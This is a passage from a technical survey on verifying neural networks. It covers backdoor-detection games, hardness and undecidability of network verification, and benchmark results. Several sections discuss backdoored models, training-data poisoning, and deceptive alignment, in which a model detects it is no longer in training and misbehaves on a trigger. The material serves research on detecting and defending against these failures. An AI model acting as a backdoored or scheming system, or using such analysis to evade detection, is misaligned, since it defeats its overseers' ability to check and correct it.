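Let d be the VC dimension of the class. With unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity between two constant multiples of dε once d is large. The proof gives explicit constants. Some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that guessing always achieves 1/2.

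So a defender can detect the change reliably if ε is small compared with 1/d. Rarer changes are easier to detect here, unlike in random testing, because the defender already has the suspect input and only needs unaffected examples from elsewhere, which are more plentiful when the change is rare.

The following attack shows why no defender can do better than the upper limit. By the definition of VC dimension, there are d inputs that the class can label in every way. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. They choose f to have random labels on those d − 1 inputs, and if the trigger is one of them, they flip its label. Random labels with one flipped are still random, so the defender can only guess. The trigger is one of these inputs with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender then loses half the time.

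### Predicting the original output

The defence uses a prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 random examples labelled by some function in the class, the method predicts that function's label at a new random input with error probability at most d/m.

The defender draws m − 1 inputs from D, labels them with the function they received, and predicts the label at the suspect input. They repeat this with r independent samples and take a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual output, they reject.

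When the defender holds f*, the labels come from f*, but almost all of them match f's. If the sample contains no point where the two functions disagree, the learner is in effect predicting f(x*). Since f*(x*) is the opposite label, a correct prediction exposes the change. Larger samples make the predictions more accurate, but they are also more likely to include a disagreement, from which the learner could learn the hidden change. To balance the two effects, the proof uses a sample size m just above 1/(5ε).

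For example, let d = 100 and ε = 10^(−6). Then m is 200,001, and each vote uses 200,000 examples.

Suppose the defender holds the original function and a random input. Each vote is wrong with probability at most 100/200,001, or about 0.0005. The errors may not be independent, because all the votes concern the same input and a hard input can make most of them wrong at once. But the expected share of wrong votes is still at most about 0.0005, so by Markov's inequality the probability that more than half are wrong, causing a false alarm, is at most about 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

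If the defender holds f* and the trigger, a vote can be wrong for two reasons. The sample may include an input where f and f* disagree, which has probability at most 200,000 × 10^(−6) = 0.2, or the prediction may be wrong even though all the labels in the sample match f. For half of the votes to be wrong, one of these causes must affect at least a quarter of them. By Markov's inequality, prediction errors affect that many votes with probability at most 0.0005/0.25 = 0.002. Because the samples are independent, the probability that at least a quarter of r samples include a disagreement is at most e^(−r/200), or about 0.00005 with 2,000 votes. The defender therefore misses the trigger with probability at most about 0.2%, and wins at least about 99.85% of games.

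Samples of 250,000 would lower the bound on false alarms to 2d/m = 0.0008. But the chance that a sample includes a disagreement could then reach a quarter, and taking more votes would no longer guarantee anything about missed triggers.

The proof can apply the error rate d/m to the trigger x* only because x* is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose x* would look for an input where the predictor usually fails.

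In the game, half of the suspect inputs are triggers, but in ordinary use they may be much rarer. With ε = 10^(−6), at most about one in a million inputs from D reveals the change, while a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about a thousand false alarms per million inputs. Nearly all alarms could then be false, so the defence would be useful mainly where someone can refuse the flagged inputs or pass them to a slower check.

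Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that needs no retraining. The defender draws a random function h from the class, with probability proportional to a starting weight times e^(−mt), where t is the share of inputs on which h differs from the function they received. They reject if h labels the suspect input x* differently. Replacing f with f* changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), which is about 7.4 for m = 1/ε. So if functions drawn near f are rarely wrong about f(x*), functions drawn near f* are wrong at most about 7.4 times as often. With suitable starting weights, the loss in confidence is at most a constant times dε ln(1/(dε)), slightly worse than for voting. One could try to approximate the draw for a real network by making small random changes to its weights.

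### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so the theorem doesn't give a practical defence. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, provided that ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ) for some fixed polynomial p.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The defender uses the efficient learner to make the predictions, and slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes are enough, or 922 votes for 99% confidence.

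A class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. The paper's example is a class of 2^n functions whose values are all independent random bits, which programs can look up in a shared random table. With high probability, no two of these functions are similar enough for the attacker to replace one with the other, so the defender can accept everything. But an efficient learner can't find a good approximation to the function that labeled its examples. This class is artificial, and the paper gives no natural example.

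Decision trees are a natural class for which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all input strings are equally likely, the defender only needs to count how many different bits the tree checks on the way to the suspect input's leaf, and reject the input if there are too many.

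Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is below 10^(−10). The defender rejects an input when its path through the tree checks 17 or more bits. A random input reaches any particular leaf at this depth with probability at most 1/2^17. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender raises a false alarm on a random input with probability below 0.8%.

The defender rarely misses a trigger. Any input that matches x* on every bit that either tree checks for x* reaches the same two leaves as x*, so f and f* disagree on it too. If the path for x* in each tree checked at most 16 bits, such inputs would make up at least 1/2^32 of the total, about 2.3 × 10^(−10), which is more than ε allows. One of the paths must therefore check at least 17 bits. Because the trigger is random, the path in f is that long with probability below 0.8%. Otherwise the long path is in f*, and the defender rejects.

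This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once, and it uses no examples. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from uniformly random examples, but one does exist for learners who can choose the inputs. A defender who has the tree can evaluate it on any input and so can run that algorithm, which makes the voting defence efficient too, though much slower.

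Christiano and colleagues call the path-length test "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function computes its output. Such tests can be harder to design for other kinds of function. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on only one of 2^n inputs, the trigger. Every gate (a single AND or OR step) in his altered formula receives each possible combination of signals with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs, so the trigger doesn't produce an unusual combination at any gate. An equivalent version of the formula contains a part that is almost never active except on the trigger, so a defender might have to rewrite a formula before testing it.

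Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some rich classes, such as the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits, contain altered functions that no efficient defender can detect noticeably better than by guessing. A defender with unlimited time would still detect them if ε were small enough compared with 1/d, so the examples contain enough information to reveal the change, but extracting it takes too long.

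The game lets the attacker choose f* directly, but an attacker who can only tamper with training data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If a known, efficient training procedure turns such examples into a model with a hidden rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover an approximation to the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't get into the model this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded for an easily learned rule and stayed at chance for a hard one. The result assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to get when triggers are rare.

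### Applying the theorem to large networks

The theorem covers functions on finite bit strings, which is not much of a restriction for networks on real hardware, and the bound doesn't depend on the length of the strings. The theorem also requires the original function to belong to the class. The game requires this of f* as well, but the proof for the voting defence doesn't use that assumption, because it already treats every sample with a disagreement as lost.

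The size of d is a bigger obstacle. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. If d is a billion, the proof guarantees 99% confidence only for ε below about 7 × 10^(−13), and each vote then takes about 300 billion examples. If ε is instead one in a billion, there are distributions and original functions for which no defender does appreciably better than guessing. But networks often learn better than VC bounds predict, and ARC points out that a defence based on learning would benefit from this.

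ARC is mainly interested in deceptive alignment, roughly the scheming discussed earlier. In this analogy, f is a model that always cooperates, and the trigger is an input that lets the altered model detect that it is no longer in training. ARC argues that ε would probably be small enough for the theorem to apply. If the number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, any bad behaviour much more common than 1/d would show up during training, which would tend to remove it.

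But the trigger in this case depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation and is not random, so ARC expects the voting defence to transfer poorly. Training new models from scratch could also reproduce the original problem. If most of them learned to misbehave on the same input, the majority output would match the bad one and the defender would accept it.

ARC's later work has moved away from this game. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set the goal of using a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling can. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 inputs to observe one, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately from about three million samples and multiply them. These estimators must not assume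 that unseen inputs resemble the ones seen. If a network that takes n-bit inputs and outputs 0 or 1 returns 1 on a hundred tested inputs, and the only other evidence is a rough argument that its average is 0, the estimate should be 100/2^n, whereas sampling would give 1.

A 2026 overview by an ARC researcher reports an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks, on average over random weights. Its estimates rest on heuristic assumptions and concern an average over inputs, so they don't prove anything about every input of a trained network. The project closest to the game is mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model produces a good-looking output for an unusual reason. The overview describes this project as "mostly on the back burner" and says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. It proposes recording structure as training adds it to the weights,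 since the final weights might be too obscure to analyse. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

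## Hardness and undecidability of checking networks

In the backdoor game, a defender with unlimited time can detect some changes that no fast defender can. Unlimited time also makes it possible to decide whether a ReLU network satisfies a linear specification on all inputs, because the network consists of finitely many linear pieces. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, and every known method takes exponential time on some networks.

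A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has such an algorithm.

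For networks, the yes/no question is whether any allowed input produces a bad output, where linear inequalities define the allowed inputs and the bad outputs. A "yes" means that the network violates its specification. In 2017, Katz and co-authors claimed that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in both halves of the proof and filled them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, reaching the same conclusion.

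### Turning a formula into a network

The proof that the problem is hard starts from logical formulas such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

Deciding whether some choice of true and false makes such a formula true is a well-known NP-complete problem called 3SAT. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, small pieces of network can do the logic:

- NOT is 1 − x.
- OR is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
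- AND is the sum of its inputs, which equals the number of inputs only if all of them are 1.

The formula above becomes the network

y = OR(a, b, c) + OR(1 − a, b, 1 − c) + OR(1 − b, c, d).

With a = 1 and the other inputs 0, all three brackets are true and y = 3. If we change c to 1, the second bracket becomes false and y drops to 2. So if the inputs could only be 0 or 1, y could reach 3 exactly when the formula can be true.

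But the inputs can be any real numbers. If we set them all to 0.5, the inputs of each OR add up to 1.5, so each OR returns 1 and y = 3. This works for every formula, including contradictory ones. We can't exclude 0.5 with linear inequalities on the input, because any that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between.

The network therefore has to detect inputs that are not bits. Katz and co-authors used the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) with a small ε, and claimed that for x between 0 and 1 its value is at most ε only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that this is wrong. At x = 0.5, for example, the value is 0. Their replacement is

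ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5,

which is the distance from x to 0.5, minus 0.5. It equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. If the output condition requires this value to be zero for every input, as well as y = 3, the network meets it exactly when the formula can be true. (Katz and co-authors had repaired this half of the proof in a different way in 2021.)

Sälzer and Lange also show that one hidden layer is enough. For the example, their network computes

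h = |a − 0.5| + |b − 0.5| + |c − 0.5| + |d − 0.5| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a − b + c − 1) − ReLU(b − c − d).

Each distance takes two ReLU units, which makes 11 units in all. With inputs from 0 to 1, the distances add up to at most 2, and they reach 2 only if every input is 0 or 1. Each of the last three terms subtracts 1 if its bracket is false. So h reaches 2 exactly where the formula is true, for instance at a = 1, b = c = d = 0. For a formula with n variables, 2 becomes n/2. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output stays below n/2 on the whole box could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

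The problem is hard even though a verifier doesn't need to detect tiny differences in the maximum of h. Suppose each bracket contains three different variables, and take a point in the box whose coordinates differ from those of the nearest corner by D in total. The distances then add up to n/2 − D, and any bracket that is false at the corner still subtracts at least 1 − D. So h never exceeds n/2 − 1 if the formula can't be true, whereas it reaches n/2 if the formula can be true. In the example, a verifier would only have to tell a maximum of 2 from a maximum of 1.

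Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even if the weights and added constants can only be 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

### Short counterexamples and long proofs

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and co-authors used the bad input as the certificate, since a program can run the network on it and check the output. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they did not show that such an input always has a short enough description.

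Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, which records whether each ReLU unit is on or off. Once these states are fixed, every unit is linear, and finding a bad input becomes a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that known algorithms solve in polynomial time. It also follows that if a bad input exists, there is one whose coordinates are reasonably short fractions.

For example, checking two cases proves that the tent function f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) never reaches 0.6 on [0, 1]. The first unit outputs x throughout the interval. If the second unit is off, then x ≤ 0.5 and f(x) = x, so reaching 0.6 would require x ≥ 0.6, which contradicts x ≤ 0.5. If it is on, then x ≥ 0.5 and f(x) = 1 − x, so reaching 0.6 would require x ≤ 0.4, which contradicts x ≥ 0.5.

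A network with k ReLU units has at most 2^k on/off patterns. If we cap k, checking the network takes time polynomial in everything else, such as the number of inputs. But 300 units allow up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

Proving a guarantee means showing that no pattern produces a bad input. Sälzer and Lange note that such universal claims are coNP-complete, meaning that their negations are NP-complete. A violation has a short certificate, but if NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, then in any proof system with efficiently checkable proofs, the shortest proofs of some true guarantees grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size. Every true linear specification of a ReLU network has a finite proof, but it may be far too long to find or store.

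### Smooth units and rounded numbers

Many networks use smooth units such as tanh or the sigmoid, e^x/(1 + e^x), which have no linear pieces to go through. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects these networks with a question the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, "for every" and "there exists". He asked whether such an algorithm still exists if the statements may also contain the exponential function. Isac and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

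An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also settle any linear specification of a sigmoid network. We could replace each unit y = sigmoid(x) with the equation (e^x + 1)y = e^x and run the algorithm on the result. Isac and colleagues prove the converse for networks that may also contain NLReLU units, which compute ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The main step recovers the logarithm for x between 0 and 1:

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

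At x = 0.5, the left side is 0 − 1.099 + 0.405, which is about −0.693, or ln 0.5. For positive numbers, c = ab whenever ln c = ln a + ln b, so conditions on such networks can express multiplication as well as addition and, by combining them, everything in Tarski's problem. However, NLReLU units are uncommon, and Isac and colleagues had not found a way to avoid using them.

The grid method from the first section can determine whether a sigmoid network's output stays within a simple limit over a bounded box, provided the largest output differs from the limit. Only the case where the two are exactly equal is unresolved. Isac and colleagues cite a result that the problem becomes NP-complete if we allow a fixed error.

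Real computers round every number, so the domain is finite and the problem is always decidable, but it can still be hard. Isac and colleagues mention that for networks whose weights and calculations use only a few bits, checking specifications about individual bits is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory, including all of NP.

A finite domain can be harder to check than a continuous one. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each input variable and output yes if the total is at least zero. When these functions are smooth, deciding whether a given variable ever affects the output is coNP-complete if the variables take discrete values, but solvable in polynomial time if they are continuous.

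Roughly speaking, the variable matters if the other terms can add up to a total in the range where changing the variable changes the answer. With continuous variables, the other terms can produce every total between their minimum and maximum, so we only have to compare two intervals. With discrete variables, there may be gaps between the possible totals, and finding a combination that lands in a narrow range is like choosing numbers from a list to hit a target sum, which is an NP-complete problem. Bassan and colleagues report no such dependence on the input domain for ordinary neural networks.

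### Transformers and strings of any length

A transformer that takes strings of any length has a countably infinite domain. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a whole string and return one number. An encoder accepts a string if this number is 1. The problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one string. Checking many specifications reduces to this problem. For example, to check that an encoder accepts only strings in which a value follows every key, we have to decide whether it accepts at least one string that breaks this rule.

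They prove that this is undecidable for encoders with hardmax attention, which averages only over the highest-scoring positions. This means that no program gives the right answer in finite time for every such encoder.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. There is a finite set of tile types, with rules about which types may be next to each other in a row and which may be one above the other. The goal is to fill a triangle whose rows contain one, two, three and so on tiles, with given types for the first and last tile. The triangle can be any size.

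A string lists the tiles row by row. If we number the rows from 0, the tile below any tile in row i comes i + 1 places later. The encoder's attention can pick out this tile and the next tile in the same row, so the encoder can check all the rules and accept exactly the correct tilings. Rows of tiles can also record the successive steps of a computer program, so if we could always tell whether a correct tiling exists, we could tell whether any given program eventually stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it in every case.

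If an encoder accepts some string, a program that tries all strings in order will eventually find one. But no general method can confirm that an encoder accepts nothing. For any reliable proof system, some encoders accept nothing but the system cannot prove it. Otherwise, a program could alternate between trying strings and searching for proofs, and it would always determine whether an encoder accepts any string.

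The problem remains undecidable if the number of bits the encoder calculates with grows with the logarithm of the string's length, but it becomes decidable if that number is fixed. An encoder with fixed precision can make only a limited number of distinctions, so we can cut pieces out of a very long accepted string without changing the output. If the encoder's position codes repeat periodically and it accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, and a program can try all strings up to that length. This result covers both hardmax attention and softmax attention, which current language models use and which gives some weight to every position.

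With arbitrary position codes and a fixed number of bits, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard. This is stronger than NP-completeness, because NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Limiting the length of the string also makes the problem decidable for any encoder that a computer can evaluate. For hardmax encoders, the problem is then NP-complete if we measure running time against the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if we measure it against the number of digits in the limit. The number of digits can be much smaller, since a limit of a million tokens takes only 20 binary digits to write.

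Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, use a different model, in which each attention step selects exactly one position. They show that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, even at fixed precision, so the hardest cases need exponential memory. These transformers can count up to 2^(2^N), about 10^308 for N = 10, although their size grows only polynomially with N. The shortest accepted string can also be doubly exponential in length, so testing every string of any practical length could still miss it.

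Sälzer and colleagues rely on hardmax in their hardness proofs and do not know whether similar results hold for softmax. They also note that existing methods for verifying transformers are incomplete, so the theorems do not apply directly to those methods. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that there has been little work on this so far.

### Rice's theorem and arbitrary AI systems

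Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that we already have a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They conclude that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system gives an acceptable output for every input.

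Given any program P, we can build a system that first runs P and then returns an acceptable output, whatever the system's own input was. This system always meets the standard if P stops, but fails it if P runs forever, because it then never returns anything. A checker that worked for every AI system would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

This argument applies only to systems that can run for an unlimited time. An ordinary feedforward network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has L bits, a program can try all 2^L inputs and run the judge on each output, so the problem is decidable, though this search is usually impractical. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this.

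They also describe a system that would defeat any verifier by running the verifier on itself and then doing the opposite of what the verifier predicted. A fixed network can't do this to the exhaustive verifier, because that verifier evaluates the network 2^L times, and the network would have to fit all those evaluations into a single evaluation of its own.

The hardmax encoders above halt on every string, but no program can decide, for every such encoder, whether it accepts at least one string. Melo and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that if we can decide whether a system halts, we can also decide its other properties. Exhaustive checking requires a finite set of inputs as well as a system that always halts.

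Rice's theorem is more relevant to agents. A language model produces one token at a time and may never produce the token that ends its reply, so developers stop it after a fixed number of tokens. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly, with no limit on the number of steps or the size of its memory, is not guaranteed to stop. Real memory is finite, but even one megabit has about 2^1,000,000 possible states. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend a much smaller bound on the number of states, such as 2^80, and suggest a step counter that forces the agent into a final state.

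The main proposal is to build systems from parts with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all with those properties. For example, a network whose last step is ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) always returns a number between 0 and 1, whatever its other weights are.

Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that runs the judge on every output and replaces a rejected output with a default one that the judge accepts. This works for any model that always stops, without inspecting its weights. But it guarantees only that the judge accepts the final output, and they acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

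### A proposed trilemma

In the March preprint *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, independent researcher Agarwal (2026) claims that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, general and tractable at once, although it can have any two of these properties. A tractable procedure finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system.

The abstract describes generality as covering the full input domain. The formal definition also requires completeness, so a general procedure must certify every aligned system. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, sound verifier that certifies only some aligned systems. For example, a verifier for the property "the output is always between 0 and 1" could check only a network's last step, certifying the network if this step is ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) and otherwise returning "unknown". This verifier is sound and very fast, and its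 certificates cover every real input. It isn't general in Agarwal's sense because it doesn't certify networks that satisfy the property for some other reason.

Agarwal accepts that a verifier can escape the trilemma by rejecting some aligned systems. So the theorem does not rule out a fast proof that a particular system is safe on all inputs, even though the paper classes "Safe for all inputs" as NP-hard or undecidable in its list of implications.

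Agarwal also writes that limiting the input domain makes certification possible again. Complete verification is still NP-hard on a bounded domain, because the networks built from 3SAT formulas have inputs between 0 and 1.

One of the proof's three lemmas shows that no sound and general procedure is tractable. This is the best-supported part of the proof. For ReLU networks, it follows from the NP-completeness result if P ≠ NP.

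Another lemma is supposed to show that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be general. It uses pairs of networks that compute the same function but differ in how aligned they are. However, the main theorem requires alignment to be a "semantic" property, which the paper defines as one that depends only on the function, so no measure of alignment can meet both conditions. Much of the evidence for such pairs concerns models that compute different functions, since they agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. One example is the game-playing system that learned to go right instead of to the coin. The lemma's proof never uses the time limit, so if it were valid, it would also rule out the slow procedure that Agarwal presents as sound and general.

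The third lemma, on procedures that are general and tractable, assumes that the verifier evaluates a system only from its outputs on finitely many inputs. A verifier that reads the weights can do better, as the proof about the tent function shows.

### Worst cases and single networks

NP-hardness and undecidability are properties of infinite collections of problems. For a single network and specification, the correct answer is either yes or no, so a program that prints that answer solves the problem. We may not know which answer is correct, but such a program exists, so the problem of checking one particular network against one specification cannot be undecidable. Even when a collection of problems is NP-complete, an algorithm could still be fast on nearly every network that people want to check.

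Isac and colleagues mention restricted classes of ReLU networks and specifications for which verification takes polynomial time. A large network can also be easy to check on a small input domain. If the weighted sum entering a ReLU unit keeps the same sign throughout the domain, the unit is either always on or always off. If this fixes 280 of 300 units, the other 20 allow at most 2^20, or about a million, on/off patterns.

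The difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. Take any network whose n inputs lie between 0 and 1, choose a 3SAT formula with n variables, build h from it as before, and add

ReLU(h − n/2 + 1)

to the output. If the formula can be true, this changes the output by 1 at every input that makes it true. If it can't, the added part is zero everywhere in the box and the function stays the same, but to prove this we have to prove that the formula can't be true. Without the extra units, the same function may be easy to check. Developers who want a guarantee can therefore choose a design or training method that favours networks with easier proofs, as long as these networks also perform well enough.

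## Proofs about one network over a continuous region

Although checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, verifiers can settle many questions about trained networks in seconds. A verifier covers uncountably many inputs in finitely many steps by computing on sets of inputs instead of single inputs.

### Bounding the output

The simplest such method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the calculation with an interval that contains all its possible values. Take the tent function f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) on [0, 1]. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), which proves that f stays within [−1, 1]. Its true range is [0, 0.5]. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary independently, when both depend on the same x. For f to reach −1, ReLU(x) would have to be 0 and 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) would have to be 1 at the same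 x, which is impossible.

We can tighten the bound by splitting the domain at 0.5. On the left half, 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero and intervals give the exact range, [0, 0.5]. On the right half, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5 and 1 and 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 1, so intervals still give only [−0.5, 1]. Cutting the right half into pieces of width w improves the bounds to −w ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.5 + w. Fifty pieces are enough to prove f(x) ≤ 0.51, but no finite number is enough to prove f(x) ≤ 0.5. With many input variables, the number of pieces grows as fast as the number of points in a grid of tests.

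Keeping track of the expression works better. On the right half, both units are on and f(x) = 1 − x, so the range there is exactly [0, 0.5].

Linear relaxation extends this idea to units that are on for some inputs and off for others. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit can be anything from l to u, with l < 0 < u. The graph of ReLU(z) lies below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and above the line αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. For the unit ReLU(x − 0.5) on the whole of [0, 1], this gives

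α(x − 0.5) ≤ ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ x/2.

Substituting these into f(x) = x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), we get

0 ≤ f(x) ≤ (1 − 2α)x + α.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the upper bound reaches 1 somewhere in the domain. With α = 1/2, it is 0.5 everywhere, which is exact and requires no splitting. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a looser one. As *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* explains, the verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes instead of fixing them in advance. In a deep network, the bounds for one layer determine the relaxation of the next, so looseness can build up across layers.

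### Splitting into cases

Relaxation alone is often not enough. For example, the larger of two numbers x and y is y + ReLU(x − y). If both lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the relaxation bounds the ReLU above by the line (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the larger of the two numbers is never more than 1. If we treat x ≥ y and x < y as separate cases, the expression equals x in the first and y in the second, so we get the correct bound of 1.

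Branch-and-bound does this systematically. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole input region. If the bound doesn't prove the specification, it picks a ReLU unit that could be on or off and creates two subproblems, one for each state. It then bounds the output in each and keeps splitting those it can't settle. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output O should satisfy O + 2.5 ≥ 0. The initial lower bound on O + 2.5 is −2.1, but the input that the relaxation suggests as a violation actually satisfies the specification, so this is a false alarm. Splitting one unit produces two subproblems, each with another false alarm. After another round of splits, two subproblems have a lower bound of 0.4, which proves the specification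 for them, while a third contains a real violation, which refutes the specification and ends the search.

When the specification is true, the search also ends, at the latest when every unit's state is fixed and a linear program gives the exact bound. Most branches close long before that. The order of the search can greatly affect its running time. Zhang and colleagues first visit the subproblems that look most likely to contain a violation, and report speed-ups of up to 80 times on some image classifiers. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* splits several units at once and then searches backwards for the point where the proof starts to succeed, which cut average running times by 17% to 30%.

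General-purpose solvers can do the same job. For an integer-programming solver, we describe the unit r = ReLU(z) with an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ua, r ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The four conditions force r = z when a = 1 and r = 0 when a = 0. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, they describe exactly the region between the lines of the linear relaxation, so such a solver starts from the same bounds and then splits on a. SMT solvers, which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic, treat "on" and "off" as true and false. When a solver finds that a combination of states is impossible, it can record this as a new rule and skip every later case that contains the combination.

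All these methods are complete for ReLU networks given enough time. In practice, users set a time limit, and a verifier that reaches it gives no verdict. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) therefore describes modern verifiers as incomplete in effect.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its advice came from a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It receives the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

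Katz and co-authors (2017) wrote an SMT solver called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. It solves the linear conditions while ignoring the ReLU units, then repairs the units whose inputs and outputs don't match, and splits a unit into its two states only if repeated repairs fail. These are four of the results:

| Property | Result | Total time |
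|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked | About 8 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no verdict for 4 | About 110 hours for the proofs |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | About 23 hours |
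| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for the one network checked | About 11 hours |

Each proof covers every real-valued input in a five-dimensional box.

The same ten properties are now a routine benchmark. In the 2026 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and refuted 47.

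### What current verifiers can solve

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on 13 tools from 11 teams. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had among the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). In 2026 it settled 3,164 queries, or 94%, proving 1,982 specifications and refuting 1,182. Nearly a third of all queries concern two tiny sentence classifiers, and without those queries the share settled is 91%.

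Results for α,β-CROWN differ greatly between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Varying inputs | Time per query | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Residual network for small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
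| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

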